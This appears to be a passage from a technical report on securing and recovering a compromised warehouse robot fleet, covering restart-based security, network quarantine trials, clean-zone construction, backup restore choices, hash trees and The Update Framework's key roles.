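When Nesti and colleagues pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control, and the small controller took over and restored the balance. Strictly speaking, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between two checks. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. They saw no such failure in their experiments.

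Nesti and colleagues also used the design on a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor with obstacles. A rover's surroundings are too varied for one equation, so the monitor used a safety envelope based on distances from a laser scanner. The network ran in a separate part of the onboard computer and could only propose movements, while the protected part controlled the motors. They report that the fallback worked on both machines.

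When the safe region is small, the monitor often interrupts normal work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this problem on mobile robots by choosing among several safety controllers as conditions change. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

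The maintenance system must not be able to alter the monitor or the small controller, just as it must not be able to alter the fixed limits on a robot's orders. *CyFence* (2025) recommends a backup controller that no attacker can reach, but notes that this is harder when a system's tasks need frequent updates. A warehouse robot's route planner may change every month, but a program that only brakes and lowers the load should need few changes. The operator could therefore keep this program in memory that technicians can rewrite only at the robot.

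### Restarting before an intruder can do damage

Switching controllers leaves the intruder's program on the computer. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, add regular restarts to remove it. After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network and debugging connections closed. A safety controller steadies the machine while another program calculates how soon the next restart must come. The computer sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle. The computer then opens its connections and starts the normal controller. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer through a wire to its reset pin, so an intruder in the software cannot block the restart.

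The safe time window is the longest time that an intruder could have full control before the restart begins without being able to cause an accident. To find it, the program considers every command an intruder might give, and checks three conditions:

1. The machine cannot reach a dangerous state before the restart is complete.
2. If the safety controller then takes over, it can avoid dangerous states.
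3. Within a set time, the safety controller can bring the machine into a region where it can keep it safe indefinitely.

If no window meets these conditions, the connections stay closed and the safety controller moves the machine further from danger before the program tries again.

For a wheeled robot that can brake safely, the calculation is simple. Let *L* be the clear distance around it, *v* its top speed, *a* its braking deceleration and *T* the restart time. In the worst case, the robot drives at top speed towards an obstacle until the restart is complete, because motors may keep obeying the last command they received. It then needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, so the safe time window is

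*w* = (*L* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v* − *T*

Suppose a robot in the invented warehouse has 12 metres of clear floor in every direction and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The table uses two restart times from Abdi and colleagues, who measured 0.39 seconds on their helicopter's controller and assumed 10 seconds for a computer running Linux.

| Top speed | Braking distance | Window with a 0.39 s restart | Window with a 10 s restart |
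|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 11.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 4.6 s | None |
| 8 m/s | 32 m | None | None |

If a worker walks at 1.5 metres per second towards the robot, which is moving at 2 metres per second, the window with the faster restart falls from 4.6 to 1.6 seconds. The robot also needs trustworthy sensors to measure the clear distance. Abdi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot physically tamper with the sensors, and their guarantee does not hold if someone jams the sensors.

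### Tests on a helicopter and a heating system

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a two-fan laboratory helicopter whose fans must not hit the surface below. The longest safe time window was 1.23 seconds. They calculated that the normal controller would be available 64.3% of the time on average, giving more weight to the helicopter's more common positions. The computer would spend the rest of the time restarting or running the safety controller.

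The researchers then attacked the helicopter's controller. One attack stopped the control program, and another replaced the sensor readings with false ones. In the worst case, a malicious program switched off the fans as soon as the safety controller handed over control. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under this attack it made no progress along its path, because the safety controller was constantly undoing the damage. An intruder who can return immediately after each restart could therefore stop a robot from working even if the robot stays safe.

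The second machine was a simulated heating and cooling system for a warehouse room, connected to the same real controller. Because a room changes temperature slowly, the safe time window could be as long as 6,235 seconds, about an hour and three-quarters. The normal controller would be available 99.9% of the time. When an attacker turned on both heaters with the outside temperature at 45 °C, the controller restarted before the room exceeded its 30 °C limit.

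### FIRED and changed software layouts

*FIRED* (2017) combines restarts with changes to the program, such as storing its data in a different place or taking a different path through its code. An attack that worked on one version is then less likely to work on the next, as with Spire's rearranged replicas.

The paper's first test machine was a Honda motorcycle engine. Its control computer restarted in 20 milliseconds, and the engine tolerated restarts every 125 milliseconds. The changes to the program's path made the program run about half as fast but had no observable effect on the engine.

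The quadcopter was harder to keep stable. An ordinary restart took about 1.5 seconds, and the quadcopter often crashed. The researchers then saved a copy of the working memory just after the flight computer started up and restored that copy at each reset, which took only 3 milliseconds. With more than a second between resets, the quadcopter flew about as steadily as without them, but at shorter intervals it began to wobble. Twenty students who watched videos of the flights noticed the wobble at intervals somewhere between half a second and one second.

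Abdi and colleagues calculated the longest time an operator can wait before a restart, while the other paper's engine and quadcopter tests showed the shortest time between restarts at which a machine still works. A practical interval must fall between these limits. If the longest wait is shorter than the shortest workable interval, restarting is unsuitable for that machine.

*FIRED* also assumes a different attacker, one who wants lasting control and avoids destroying the machine. Its experiments measured stability during resets, so they do not show that the quadcopter would survive an intruder who tried to crash it. The paper also calculated, but did not test on the road, that a 100-millisecond reset after every second of operation would reduce a car's average braking deceleration by about 9%, from 8 metres per second squared.

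### What has followed since 2017

Later researchers have developed the approach in these two early papers under the name software rejuvenation. In *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018), Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues extended it to a drone following a planned path. The drone closes its communications during each refresh and afterwards accepts new points on the path only if it can verify who sent them. They tested this on a simulated quadcopter.

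A controller can also restart when its software crashes instead of on a timer. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares the two approaches and shows that a machine that waits for a crash stays compromised until one happens. An intruder who keeps the software running could therefore avoid a restart.

Other researchers try to avoid restarting the controller. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) trains a neural network to imitate each section of a vehicle's control program. If a monitor detects an attack on one section, the network replaces it. In five simulated missions under attack, vehicles ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destination, compared with 48.2 metres when a fixed default value replaced the section. The researchers counted anything under 10 metres as a success because of errors in satellite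 positioning, but a 10-metre error would be far too large in a warehouse aisle. *Chameleon* also assumes that the attacker does not have administrator rights, which an intruder in the maintenance system would have.

### Repeated attacks and slow-loading controllers

A restart removes the intruder's program but leaves the flaw that let it in. Suppose an attacker has probability *p* of causing damage between two restarts, and each attempt is independent. After *k* intervals, the chance of damage is

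1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in each interval between restarts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds reaches 63% after 100 intervals. Changing the software's layout can lower the chance per interval, but it gives little protection against someone who logs in with a stolen maintenance password. Abdi and colleagues show that restarting at fixed intervals can make things worse when an attack is most likely to succeed soon after startup, because each restart gives the attacker another opportunity.

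Frequent restarts also disrupt communication with the fleet controller. A robot with a 4.6-second window may spend much of it reconnecting to the network and retrieving its current order. It could keep the order in memory during the restart, but an intruder might have changed it. *FIRED* has the same problem with information that must survive a reset, such as sensor calibration and flight routes.

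A large AI controller adds loading time. Suppose a learned model takes 60 seconds to load. If a robot moving at 2 metres per second had to wait for the model before it could brake, it would travel 120 metres. Loading a small safety controller first avoids this, but the robot must stand still while the model loads. With a 4.6-second window, it would work only about 7% of the time.

The quadcopter's saved copy of memory is little help with a large model, whose weights can occupy gigabytes. Small flight computers have at most a few megabytes of memory, and neither of the 2017 papers tested a controller as large as such a model. Designers could put the model on a separate computer that restarts less often, and place the safety controller between that computer and the motors. The safety controller would limit what a compromised model could make the robot do, but an intruder would remain on the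 model's computer for longer.

### When a restart is enough

A restart removes an intruder only if everything the robot loads afterwards is clean. NASA's cFS software for satellites, for example, runs startup scripts from permanent memory and can restore data that applications saved earlier. According to *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), the software may reload compromised code, settings or data this way without independently verifying them.

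| What the intruder has changed or taken | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Programs in working memory only | Restart from clean, protected software |
| Startup scripts, settings or saved data | Delete or verify them, then restart |
| The stored software | Reinstall verified software |
| The startup program or restart timer | Reinstall it from outside the robot or replace the part |
| Passwords or keys | Revoke them, besides cleaning the robot |

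Frequent restarts can also keep an intruder from changing permanent memory. The microcontrollers in *FIRED* take about 670 milliseconds to erase and rewrite the smallest block of this memory. Restarting the engine computer every 125 milliseconds would interrupt the process, but the quadcopter needed more than a second between restarts, long enough for an attacker to finish unless the memory was locked.

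In the hypothetical warehouse, the maintenance server can rewrite the stored software on all 60 robots, so a restart might load the intruder's version again. Staff need to reinstall each robot's software from a verified backup. If the safety controller is in memory that the server could never write to, restarting with the network closed would at least give staff a trustworthy way to brake the robot and lower its load while it waits to be reinstalled.

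## Laboratory trials of quarantine, and how a clean zone is built

Until technicians reinstall a compromised robot's software, an intruder may still reach the robot over the network and use it to attack robots they have already cleaned. Staff therefore need to block the robot's communication and run the repairs from machines the intruder cannot reach. Two papers from 2026 report tests of quarantine or automatic defence on real robots. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of a clean zone, so its design must draw on industrial standards and general security practice.

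### Microsegmentation

Many company networks let any machine inside connect to any other. If the 60 robots in the invented warehouse share such a network, there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible connections between robots, and an intruder in one robot can try to attack the other 59 directly. Microsegmentation divides a network into small segments, sometimes of a single machine, and allows only the connections that the work requires. If each robot may connect only to the message broker, 60 connections remain, none of them between two robots.

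CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) describes an arrangement in which an enforcement point, such as a firewall, receives connection requests and queries a separate decision point. The decision point applies the operator's rules to information about the user, device and connection, and the enforcement point allows or refuses the connection based on the result. An intruder who controls the decision point does not need to break the firewall, because the firewall will carry out false decisions.

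Operators can enforce the rules with software agents on each device or with equipment in the network. CISA notes that agents may not run on industrial equipment or small connected devices, while network equipment can enforce rules only on traffic that passes through it. Network equipment has an advantage for a suspect fleet because the maintenance server could have altered any agent on the robots. CISA also advises operators to work out how an intruder could bypass a segment, and to monitor any bypass they cannot block.

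Strict rules can break functions the operator has forgotten. CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them, to find these functions. In a robot fleet, such a test might reveal that robots contact lift controls directly. Audits between neighbouring robots, like RoboRebound's, would also fail if robots could connect only to the broker.

### The Texas A&M trial

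*Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (Raval, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of automatic quarantine at Texas A&M University. The team used three TurtleBots, small wheeled robots common in research, each with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. A desktop computer was the master controller. A commercial gatekeeper device from the security company ColorTokens permitted or blocked traffic between machines on the local network, and the team managed its rules through ColorTokens' cloud service.

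Each machine had one tag for its function and another for whether it was infected. The controller's segment allowed only the traffic needed for commands. Robots tagged as healthy could exchange messages with the controller and with each other. Tagging a robot as infected moved it to a segment that blocked all traffic in both directions.

A script on the master controller ran this process. Every five minutes, it fetched the list of machines and their tags. If someone had marked a robot as infected, the script sent the change to the cloud service, which assigned the robot to the blocked segment and passed the new rule to the gatekeeper. No person had to approve the change.

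The team first checked normal traffic with the gatekeeper in place and found no loss of performance. They then tagged the robots as infected, and the new rules reached the gatekeeper within one cycle. The controller tried to contact a blocked robot with ping, which tests whether a machine answers, and with SSH, a remote login program. It sent 17 test packets and received no replies. When the team reset the tags, communication resumed without a restart.

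The trial shows that a commercial tool can cut off real robots automatically once the robots have the right tag. It is much weaker evidence that the rest of a fleet can keep working. Raval and colleagues conclude that healthy machines stayed available, but they had flagged all three robots in the run they report, so no healthy robot remained. They measured network traffic and reported no measurements of the robots' movement.

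The team set the tags without a live detector to test the segmentation separately. In earlier work they developed detectors that combine network data with physical data, such as a robot's position. Any real detector will miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, and with no human approval, a false alarm would cut off a healthy robot. The robots also made no attempt to get around the gatekeeper. Ping and SSH test only two of the three main kinds of traffic the rule was meant to block. The third, UDP, often carries sensor readings and commands between robots.

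The five-minute cycle is the tool's default, and users can shorten it. With the default, a robot that a detector flags just after a check stays connected for almost five minutes. The average delay is two and a half minutes. At 2 metres per second, a robot could drive 600 metres in five minutes.

Even an immediate block would not stop a moving robot. A healthy robot would finish its released route, and the fleet controller could no longer send it a stop order or receive its position. Staff can order the robot to stop before they block it, or leave a connection open only for stop orders and position reports. Stopping a compromised robot still requires a mechanism like RoboRebound's actuator chip.

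In the trial, the team recovered the robot by clearing its infection tag. They did not check the integrity of its software before reconnecting it. In their design, software on the robot can also set this tag, so an intruder who controlled the robot might be able to keep it marked as healthy.

The script that enforced the quarantine ran on the master controller, so an intruder there could have released every quarantined robot or blocked every healthy one. The script also needed the cloud service to change the rules, so staff who cut the internet connection to keep an intruder out could lose control of the quarantine. Raval and colleagues did not test either situation.

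One of the four authors works for ColorTokens, which also supplied the tool and helped to fund the research. The paper acknowledges that the trial covered only three robots in a controlled setting and left out the detector.

### A defended humanoid and a defended mower

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports a before-and-after test of a defence that runs on the robot. Most of the paper concerns the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. He argues that a certificate issued once cannot remain reliable when AI agents keep finding new flaws, and offers the test as evidence that products need continuous defence.

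The test used Unitree's G1 humanoid and Hookii's mower. The AI agent CAI attacked each robot first without added protection, then with the robot protected by Alias Robotics' Robot Immune System. This product combines a firewall, stricter settings and activity logs with a second AI agent that detects intrusions and responds to them.

| | G1 humanoid | Hookii mower |
|---|---|---|
| Attack objectives achieved without the product | 79% | 75% |
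| Attack objectives achieved with the product | 14% | 8% |
| Time to flag the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| State of the robot afterwards | Still operating | Safely halted |

On the humanoid, the defending agent flagged an unusual Bluetooth setup request, recognised an attempt to insert commands, and replaced encryption keys that the whole fleet shared. On the mower, it closed an unprotected debugging service, cut the path to the message server and restored the boundary of the mowing area. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the attacker never gained full control of the protected humanoid's computer or overrode the mower's safety functions.

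The paper does not give the number of runs or list the attack objectives, so readers cannot calculate how much chance affected the percentages or judge how serious the remaining 14% and 8% were. The caption to the response timelines also describes the defender's actions and timings as illustrative. It gives 8 seconds as the time to contain the attack on the humanoid, while the results table gives 8 seconds as the time to flag it.

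The test compared an unprotected robot with the complete product, so it does not show how much of the protection came from the AI agent and how much from the firewall. An engineer could have closed the mower's debugging service without any AI. Mayoral-Vilches, the paper's only author, works for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the result. The large differences justify an independent test, but they are not enough for an operator to expect the same protection.

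Whether the mower's defense succeeded depends on how success is defined, because the attack failed but the mower also stopped working. Mayoral-Vilches cites an earlier study of 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, in which the defenders fixed 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of attempts. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, as they would in a fleet that must keep working, their advantage was no longer statistically significant.

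In both tests, the attack came from outside the maintenance system. An intruder inside it might be able to remove the defending software from every robot, and Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defending agent is a possible target.

### Zones and conduits

Industrial engineers plan separation with the IEC 62443 standards, which divide a system into zones and conduits. The part on system design, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC, 2020), defines a zone as a group of assets chosen by risk or by other criteria, such as importance, function, location or responsible organisation. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share the same security requirements. Every asset belongs to a zone or a conduit. The operator assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and sets a target security level for it.

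The standard has separate requirements for dividing control equipment from business computers, and for separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. If the operator cannot separate the safety equipment, the whole zone counts as safety-related. Under these rules, a technician's laptop and a supplier's remote access each belong in their own zone, even if both serve the same robot.

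In the invented warehouse, staff could use the following zones during the recovery. The last two make up the clean zone.

| Zone | Contents | Connections that staff allow |
|---|---|---|
| Old maintenance | Maintenance server and technicians' existing laptops | Evidence out, in one direction |
| Suspect fleet | Robots not yet admitted, old replicas and old broker | Evidence out, in one direction |
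| Safety | Emergency stops and gate switches | Wired stop signals |
| Recovery | New administrators' computers, keys and verified tools | Evidence in; a cable to one robot at a time |
| Working fleet | New fleet controller, new broker and admitted robots | Orders and status messages within the zone |

Separating the recovery machines from the working fleet limits the damage if staff admit a compromised robot by mistake. The robot can send status messages to the new controller but cannot connect to the computer that issues keys.

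Zones offer little protection if one maintenance server can still install software in all of them. The operator therefore has to limit both which machines each conduit connects and what it can carry.

### When the maintenance server runs the quarantine tool

Suppose the maintenance server in the invented warehouse also runs the quarantine tool. The tool stores the health tags and sends rules to a gatekeeper between the robots' radio network and the broker. Staff tag the eight robots that appear in the update log, and the screen shows them as blocked. The intruder may have altered the tool to display this result without changing any rules. The intruder could also tag the other 52 robots and stop the whole warehouse.

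The attackers who hit Stryker appear to have misused a protective function in a similar way. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, they reportedly used the management console's built-in remote wipe, which normally protects data on lost or stolen devices.

The warehouse staff therefore have to work on the equipment directly. They first clear people from the floor, because the intruder may have programmed robots to react when the server disappears. Then they cut the links in this order:

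1. They unplug the maintenance server from the robots, the replicas and the gatekeeper. This comes before the internet connection because the server may already contain malicious jobs that will run at a set time. Staff leave the server switched on, since evidence in its working memory disappears when the power goes off.
2. They disconnect the supplier's remote access, any cloud services and the robots' own links to the outside. Sabouri describes CloudSail, a service through which Unitree robots kept continuous connections to the manufacturer's servers, possibly without the operator's knowledge. Staff should therefore look for such links before an incident.
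3. They order all the robots to pause, then unplug the broker. If the pause order fails, healthy robots will still stop at the end of their released routes, within about 13 seconds in the earlier example of a 20-metre route. Staff treat any robot still moving after that as dangerous. A robot that has stopped remains suspect.
4. They switch off the eight robots in the log at the battery, after securing their loads and copying any evidence that would be lost with the power.

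| Stage | Robots that can receive network orders | Source of the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance server unplugged | All 60 | Old fleet controller, which may be compromised |
| Outside links cut | All 60 | Same controller, now harder for the intruder to reach |
| Broker unplugged | None | None |
| First 20 robots admitted | 20 | New fleet controller in the clean zone |

The warehouse is at a standstill between the third and fourth stages. The operator can shorten this gap by keeping the clean zone's equipment ready. If a complete stop would cause serious harm, staff could leave the old controller connected to one group of suspect robots in an area with a strong physical barrier around it and nobody inside. The intruder might still damage the goods and equipment there.

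Staff also need a quarantine that works without the maintenance server. They can set the block-all rule at the gatekeeper's own console, provided the server could not have altered the gatekeeper's software or learned its password. Otherwise, they have to replace the gatekeeper or unplug the radio access points. They should then test the block by trying to reach a quarantined robot and checking that its messages do not get out.

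### Radio links, chargers and laptops

A gatekeeper cannot block a direct Bluetooth connection between two robots, because the messages never pass through it. Sabouri cites research that demonstrated an attack that could spread from robot to robot through a fleet over Bluetooth. The HOBOT window cleaner accepted Bluetooth commands from about 70 metres, which is farther than the roughly 55 metres from the centre of a square 6,000-square-metre building to its corners. Metal shelves would probably shorten the range, but staff should not rely on them.

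Staff have to turn off a suspect robot's power or disconnect its radio, because an intruder who controls the software can switch Bluetooth back on if it is only disabled in the settings. They should also disable Bluetooth on the robots they admit to the clean zone, unless the work requires it, so that a suspect robot elsewhere in the building cannot use it to attack them.

Some chargers exchange data with a robot about its battery. If a compromised robot could alter a charger's software, the charger might compromise the next robot that docked there. Staff can reserve certain chargers for admitted robots, but they have to clean those chargers first and remove any link to the old network. Disconnecting the data cable could be unsafe, because the charger may need it to set a safe current. A charger that supplies power without exchanging data avoids this problem.

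Technicians can carry laptops across every network boundary. A technician might connect a laptop to a suspect robot to copy its log, then use the same laptop to adjust a clean robot. At six robots a day, a technician could connect one laptop to the entire invented fleet in ten days. A laptop that received tools from the old maintenance server is suspect even if it has never been connected to any of the eight robots in the log.

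Staff can mark laptops, memory sticks and spare storage cards with one colour for the suspect side and another for the clean side. They erase and rebuild anything with the suspect colour before it enters the clean zone, or they destroy it. Some devices are hard to clean with certainty because an intruder may have changed the small program that starts them. Replacing a cheap memory stick is safer than trying to clean it.

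### Building the clean zone in order

The clean zone starts with computers that the old maintenance system has never managed. The operator can buy them new or keep them sealed in storage, and should get the operating system from its maker over a connection that does not pass through the warehouse network. The zone needs its own network switch, radio access points and time source. A virtual machine on an existing server is not independent, because an intruder who controls the server can alter it.

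Staff also need to know what the old network provided. US Department of Defense guidance lists mapping data flows as one way to limit an intruder's movement. Staff can use such a map to give the new fleet controller a separate connection to the lifts in advance. Otherwise, they might discover the need halfway through the recovery and reconnect the clean zone to the old network to get the lifts working.

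Next, the administrators create new accounts on the clean machines instead of copying the old staff directory, because the intruder may have added an account to it or stolen its passwords. Password resets must not go through the old email system. Each administrator should have a separate account and a new physical security key. The zone can require two people to approve powerful actions, such as issuing keys or installing software on more than one robot.

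The administrators then create a root key on a computer that has never been on a network and never will be. They keep the private half of the key there, or on separate devices that they lock away. They might split it among three people so that any two can use it together. A thief who stole one share then couldn't sign anything, and losing one share wouldn't lock the administrators out. As in Uptane, the administrators use the root key only to authorize and revoke other keys. They keep one of these other keys on a computer in the recovery zone, which uses it to issue certificates to robots.

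Robots need the public half of the root key to check these certificates. Staff install it by cable, because an intruder on the old network could substitute a different key. Checking whether a robot's startup program is clean requires a root of trust in the robot itself, because the offline root cannot be used for that check.

Once the keys are in place, staff add the tools for installing and checking robot software. They obtain new copies from the manufacturers and compare each copy's fingerprint with one the manufacturer supplies through another channel, such as a phone call to a known number. A fingerprint on the same download page proves little if the intruder could change both the software and the fingerprint. Staff can repeat the comparison on a second clean computer of a different make, because an altered checking program might report a false match.

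Investigators also need logs from the suspect side. A data diode, usually an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, lets the logs in without letting the intruder receive anything back. The receiving computer cannot request missing data, so the sender has to send everything more than once. If a log has 10,000 blocks and each has a 1% chance of being lost, one transmission would lose about 100 blocks. After three transmissions with independent losses, there is about a 1% chance that at least one block is still missing. A short interruption can destroy many neighbouring blocks together, so the sender should spread the repeats over time.

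A one-way link still lets harmful files in. An intruder could write a log entry that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. Staff should read the files on a separate computer with no access to keys or tools, convert what they need to plain text, and erase that computer regularly. For small amounts of data, write-once discs are a cheaper alternative to a diode, but they need the same precautions.

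### Admitting each robot

Staff in the invented warehouse set up a fenced bay and admit one robot at a time. They wheel it in with its motors and radios off, connect it by cable and reinstall its software from the recovery zone. They then verify which software the robot holds, for example by remote attestation, before deleting its old keys and giving it its own new certificate and the current epoch number. Finally, they test its brakes and emergency stop inside the fence, and two people sign the record.

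A robot receives its new certificate after it has been cleaned because the certificate proves only that the robot holds a certain key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in humanoid robots, describes how the security functions of ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, can enforce such certificates. Machines verify each other's identity when they connect, and the framework rejects any unauthorised program that tries to send or receive control messages. A compromised robot with a valid certificate would still pass this check.

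Certificates that expire after a day limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. But the robots then need a new certificate from the recovery zone every day, so a failure there lasting more than a day would stop them. The operator can keep a spare computer for issuing certificates, but it needs the same protection as the main one.

At half an hour per robot, two bays can admit 20 robots in five hours and all 60 in 15. A robot loses its admission and has to go through a bay again if it connects to a device from the suspect side, if a technician accesses it with an unapproved laptop, or if staff lose track of where it has been. Without this rule, a robot could pick up the intruder's software after admission and carry it back to the new fleet.

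Even a small error rate is likely to add up across the fleet. If the checks have a 1% chance of missing each compromised robot, and the intruder altered all 60, the chance of admitting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If the intruder altered only the eight in the log, it is about 8%. Staff can limit the damage by allowing admitted robots to connect only to the new broker and by recording which robots they admitted in each batch of ten. If one later misbehaves, they can withdraw its batch for inspection while the other batches keep working.

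Working in batches does not help if staff install the same malicious software on every robot. The warehouse's own backups are the quickest source of a complete software set, but the old maintenance server may have made them after the intruder arrived.

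## Restoring software from backups and verifying it

Staff can lower this risk by restoring as little as possible from the backups. They can get most programs from the makers or rebuild them from source code, so they need the backups mainly for the warehouse's own records and any models trained on site. They do this work on the clean computers in the recovery zone.

### What staff have to recover

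| Item | Source other than the backups | What may exist only in the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | The makers' signed releases | Usually nothing |
| Control programs | Source code | Local changes that nobody recorded |
| Settings | Written configuration; new measurements of each robot | Adjustments that technicians made by hand |
| Keys | New keys from the clean zone | Nothing worth restoring |
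| Maps | Building plans or a new survey | Later additions, such as closed aisles |
| Task records | The company's order system and a stock count | The history of each pallet's movements |
| Model weights | The supplier's copy, or retraining | Weights trained on site, if nobody kept the training data |
| The AI controller's memory | None | Everything |

Staff should not restore keys even from a backup that predates the break-in, because the intruder may have copied them since.

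Rebuilding a program means using a compiler to turn its source code, the text that programmers write, into the file a robot runs. An intruder could have changed the source code or the compiler. The Uptane standard does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the system that builds the software. It suggests combining Uptane with other tools, such as in-toto, which records who carried out each step of a build.

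Staff can compare the source code with copies on the developers' computers. Two people can then build the program on separate clean machines and compare the hashes of the resulting files. The hashes will match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Many builds insert the date or the computer's name, so developers have to remove these differences in advance. A match is good evidence that neither machine altered the program, but any harmful code in the source will be in both builds.

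### Choosing a restore point

Suppose the invented warehouse backs up its maintenance server every Sunday. On Thursday 25 June, a technician finds the unknown administrator account. According to the server's log, eight robots received the update on Tuesday 16 June. The internet provider's records, which the intruder could not edit, show a connection from an unfamiliar country to the supplier's remote access on Wednesday 27 May. The person connecting may have been the intruder or an engineer on a business trip.

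The staff estimate a 70% chance that the May connection was the break-in, a 20% chance that the intruder got in on 15 or 16 June, and a 10% chance that the break-in happened before 24 May. They assume that each day of lost changes would cost €2,000 to reconstruct and that restoring the intruder's software would cost €500,000. The expected cost of restoring a backup is therefore €2,000 times its age in days, plus €500,000 times the chance that the intruder was already inside when the server made it.

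| Backup | Age at the alert | Chance the intruder was already inside | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 4 days | 100% | €508,000 |
| 14 June | 11 days | 80% | €422,000 |
| 31 May | 25 days | 80% | €450,000 |
| 24 May | 32 days | 10% | €114,000 |
| 17 May | 39 days | 8% | €118,000 |
| 1 March | 116 days | 2% | €242,000 |

The 31 May backup is worse than the 14 June one because it loses two more weeks of changes and is no safer. Staff therefore need to consider only the last backup before each date the intruder might have entered. The choice between 24 May and 17 May depends on guesses, such as the cost of restoring the intruder. If that cost were €1 million instead, 17 May would be slightly cheaper. The calculation is also cautious, because an intruder who was inside on a given Sunday may not have changed anything yet.

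Staff can use different restore points for programs and records. They can take control programs from 24 May, or rebuild them, and take task records from 21 June, because they can check the records against the stock on the shelves. This recovers most of the lost month without running any program from a doubtful backup. They should convert the records to plain text before restoring them, as they do with logs from the suspect side.

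Comparing hashes between backups can help to date the intrusion. If staff find a malicious file in the latest backup, they can check whether it is in the middle one and keep halving the range until they find the earliest backup that contains it. This takes about six checks for 52 weekly backups, and it works if the file stayed in place after the intruder added it. The date of that earliest backup is only the latest possible date for the break-in, because the intruder may have been inside for months before adding the file.

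At the larger Polish heat and power plant, investigators found suspicious activity from nine months before the attack. An operator who keeps only eight weekly backups would have no backup from before such an intrusion. Also keeping monthly backups for a year would add only 12 copies.

An old backup is useful only if the intruder could not have changed it. Uptane recommends that an automated process copy every file in the image repository, along with its hash, to a separate offline system. It also recommends letting the director's automated processes add records to their database and read them, but not change or delete them. An operator could apply the same rule to backup storage. A compromised maintenance server could then add bad backups but not change or delete good ones.

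### Checking a copy with a hash tree

Suppose a backup contains four files: firmware, settings, a map and model weights. Staff could keep a separate list of four hashes, but a hash tree combines them into one. Using *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, they first hash each file:

*h*₁ = *H*(firmware), *h*₂ = *H*(settings), *h*₃ = *H*(map), *h*₄ = *H*(weights)

They then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair:

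*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

Finally, they calculate the top hash:

*top* = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

A change to any file changes the top hash, so staff only have to sign and protect that value. A robot can check the map without the other three files. It hashes the map to get *h*₃, hashes *h*₃ together with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, hashes *h*₁₂ together with *h*₃₄, and compares the result with the signed top hash. With 1,024 files, it would need ten extra hashes instead of the 1,023 other files.

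The tree also helps staff find a change. If two backups have different top hashes but the same *h*₁₂, their firmware and settings are identical, so the map or the weights must differ. The top hash also identifies a particular combination of files. Once staff have tested firmware, settings, map and weights together, they can sign the top hash of that set, and a robot can then reject a mixture of files from different sets.

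### Why a valid signature may prove little

A signature on the top hash shows that someone with access to the private key approved the files the hash covers. If the maintenance server held the key, that person may have been the intruder.

An attacker who can get any file signed does not need to steal the key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the two as equivalent, because the computers that receive the file cannot tell the difference. The paper cites a 2008 break-in at Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system. The attacker got Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed the key was safe because it was in hardware that nobody could read without physical access. But the company had no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting the malicious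 files.

In the same month, someone broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a related version of Linux. Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old key. If the attacker had obtained the old key, they could have sent users a false replacement in the same way.

In the invented warehouse, staff can trust a signature dated before 27 May only if separate evidence shows that the signed file existed before that date, because whoever holds the key can write any date on a signature. For example, staff could print the top hash of each Sunday's backup and lock the sheet in a safe. A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, is written as 64 characters, so a person can compare it by eye in a few minutes.

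### How The Update Framework divides authority

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for software update systems that limits the damage from stolen keys. Work on it began in 2009, after two of its designers found security flaws in popular Linux package managers, which install and update software. TUF also drew on the updater for the Tor privacy network. Uptane adapts TUF for vehicles by adding the director, a server that chooses files for each vehicle. The Uptane standard lists autonomous aircraft and connected devices as other possible uses, but doesn't mention warehouse robots.

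TUF's four main roles are root, targets, snapshot and timestamp, each with its own keys. They do the same jobs as in Uptane, where the targets role signs the catalogue of approved files. Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release", worked out what an attacker could do with each set of stolen keys if they could also answer a computer's update requests.

| Stolen keys | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Mix files from different releases |
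|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
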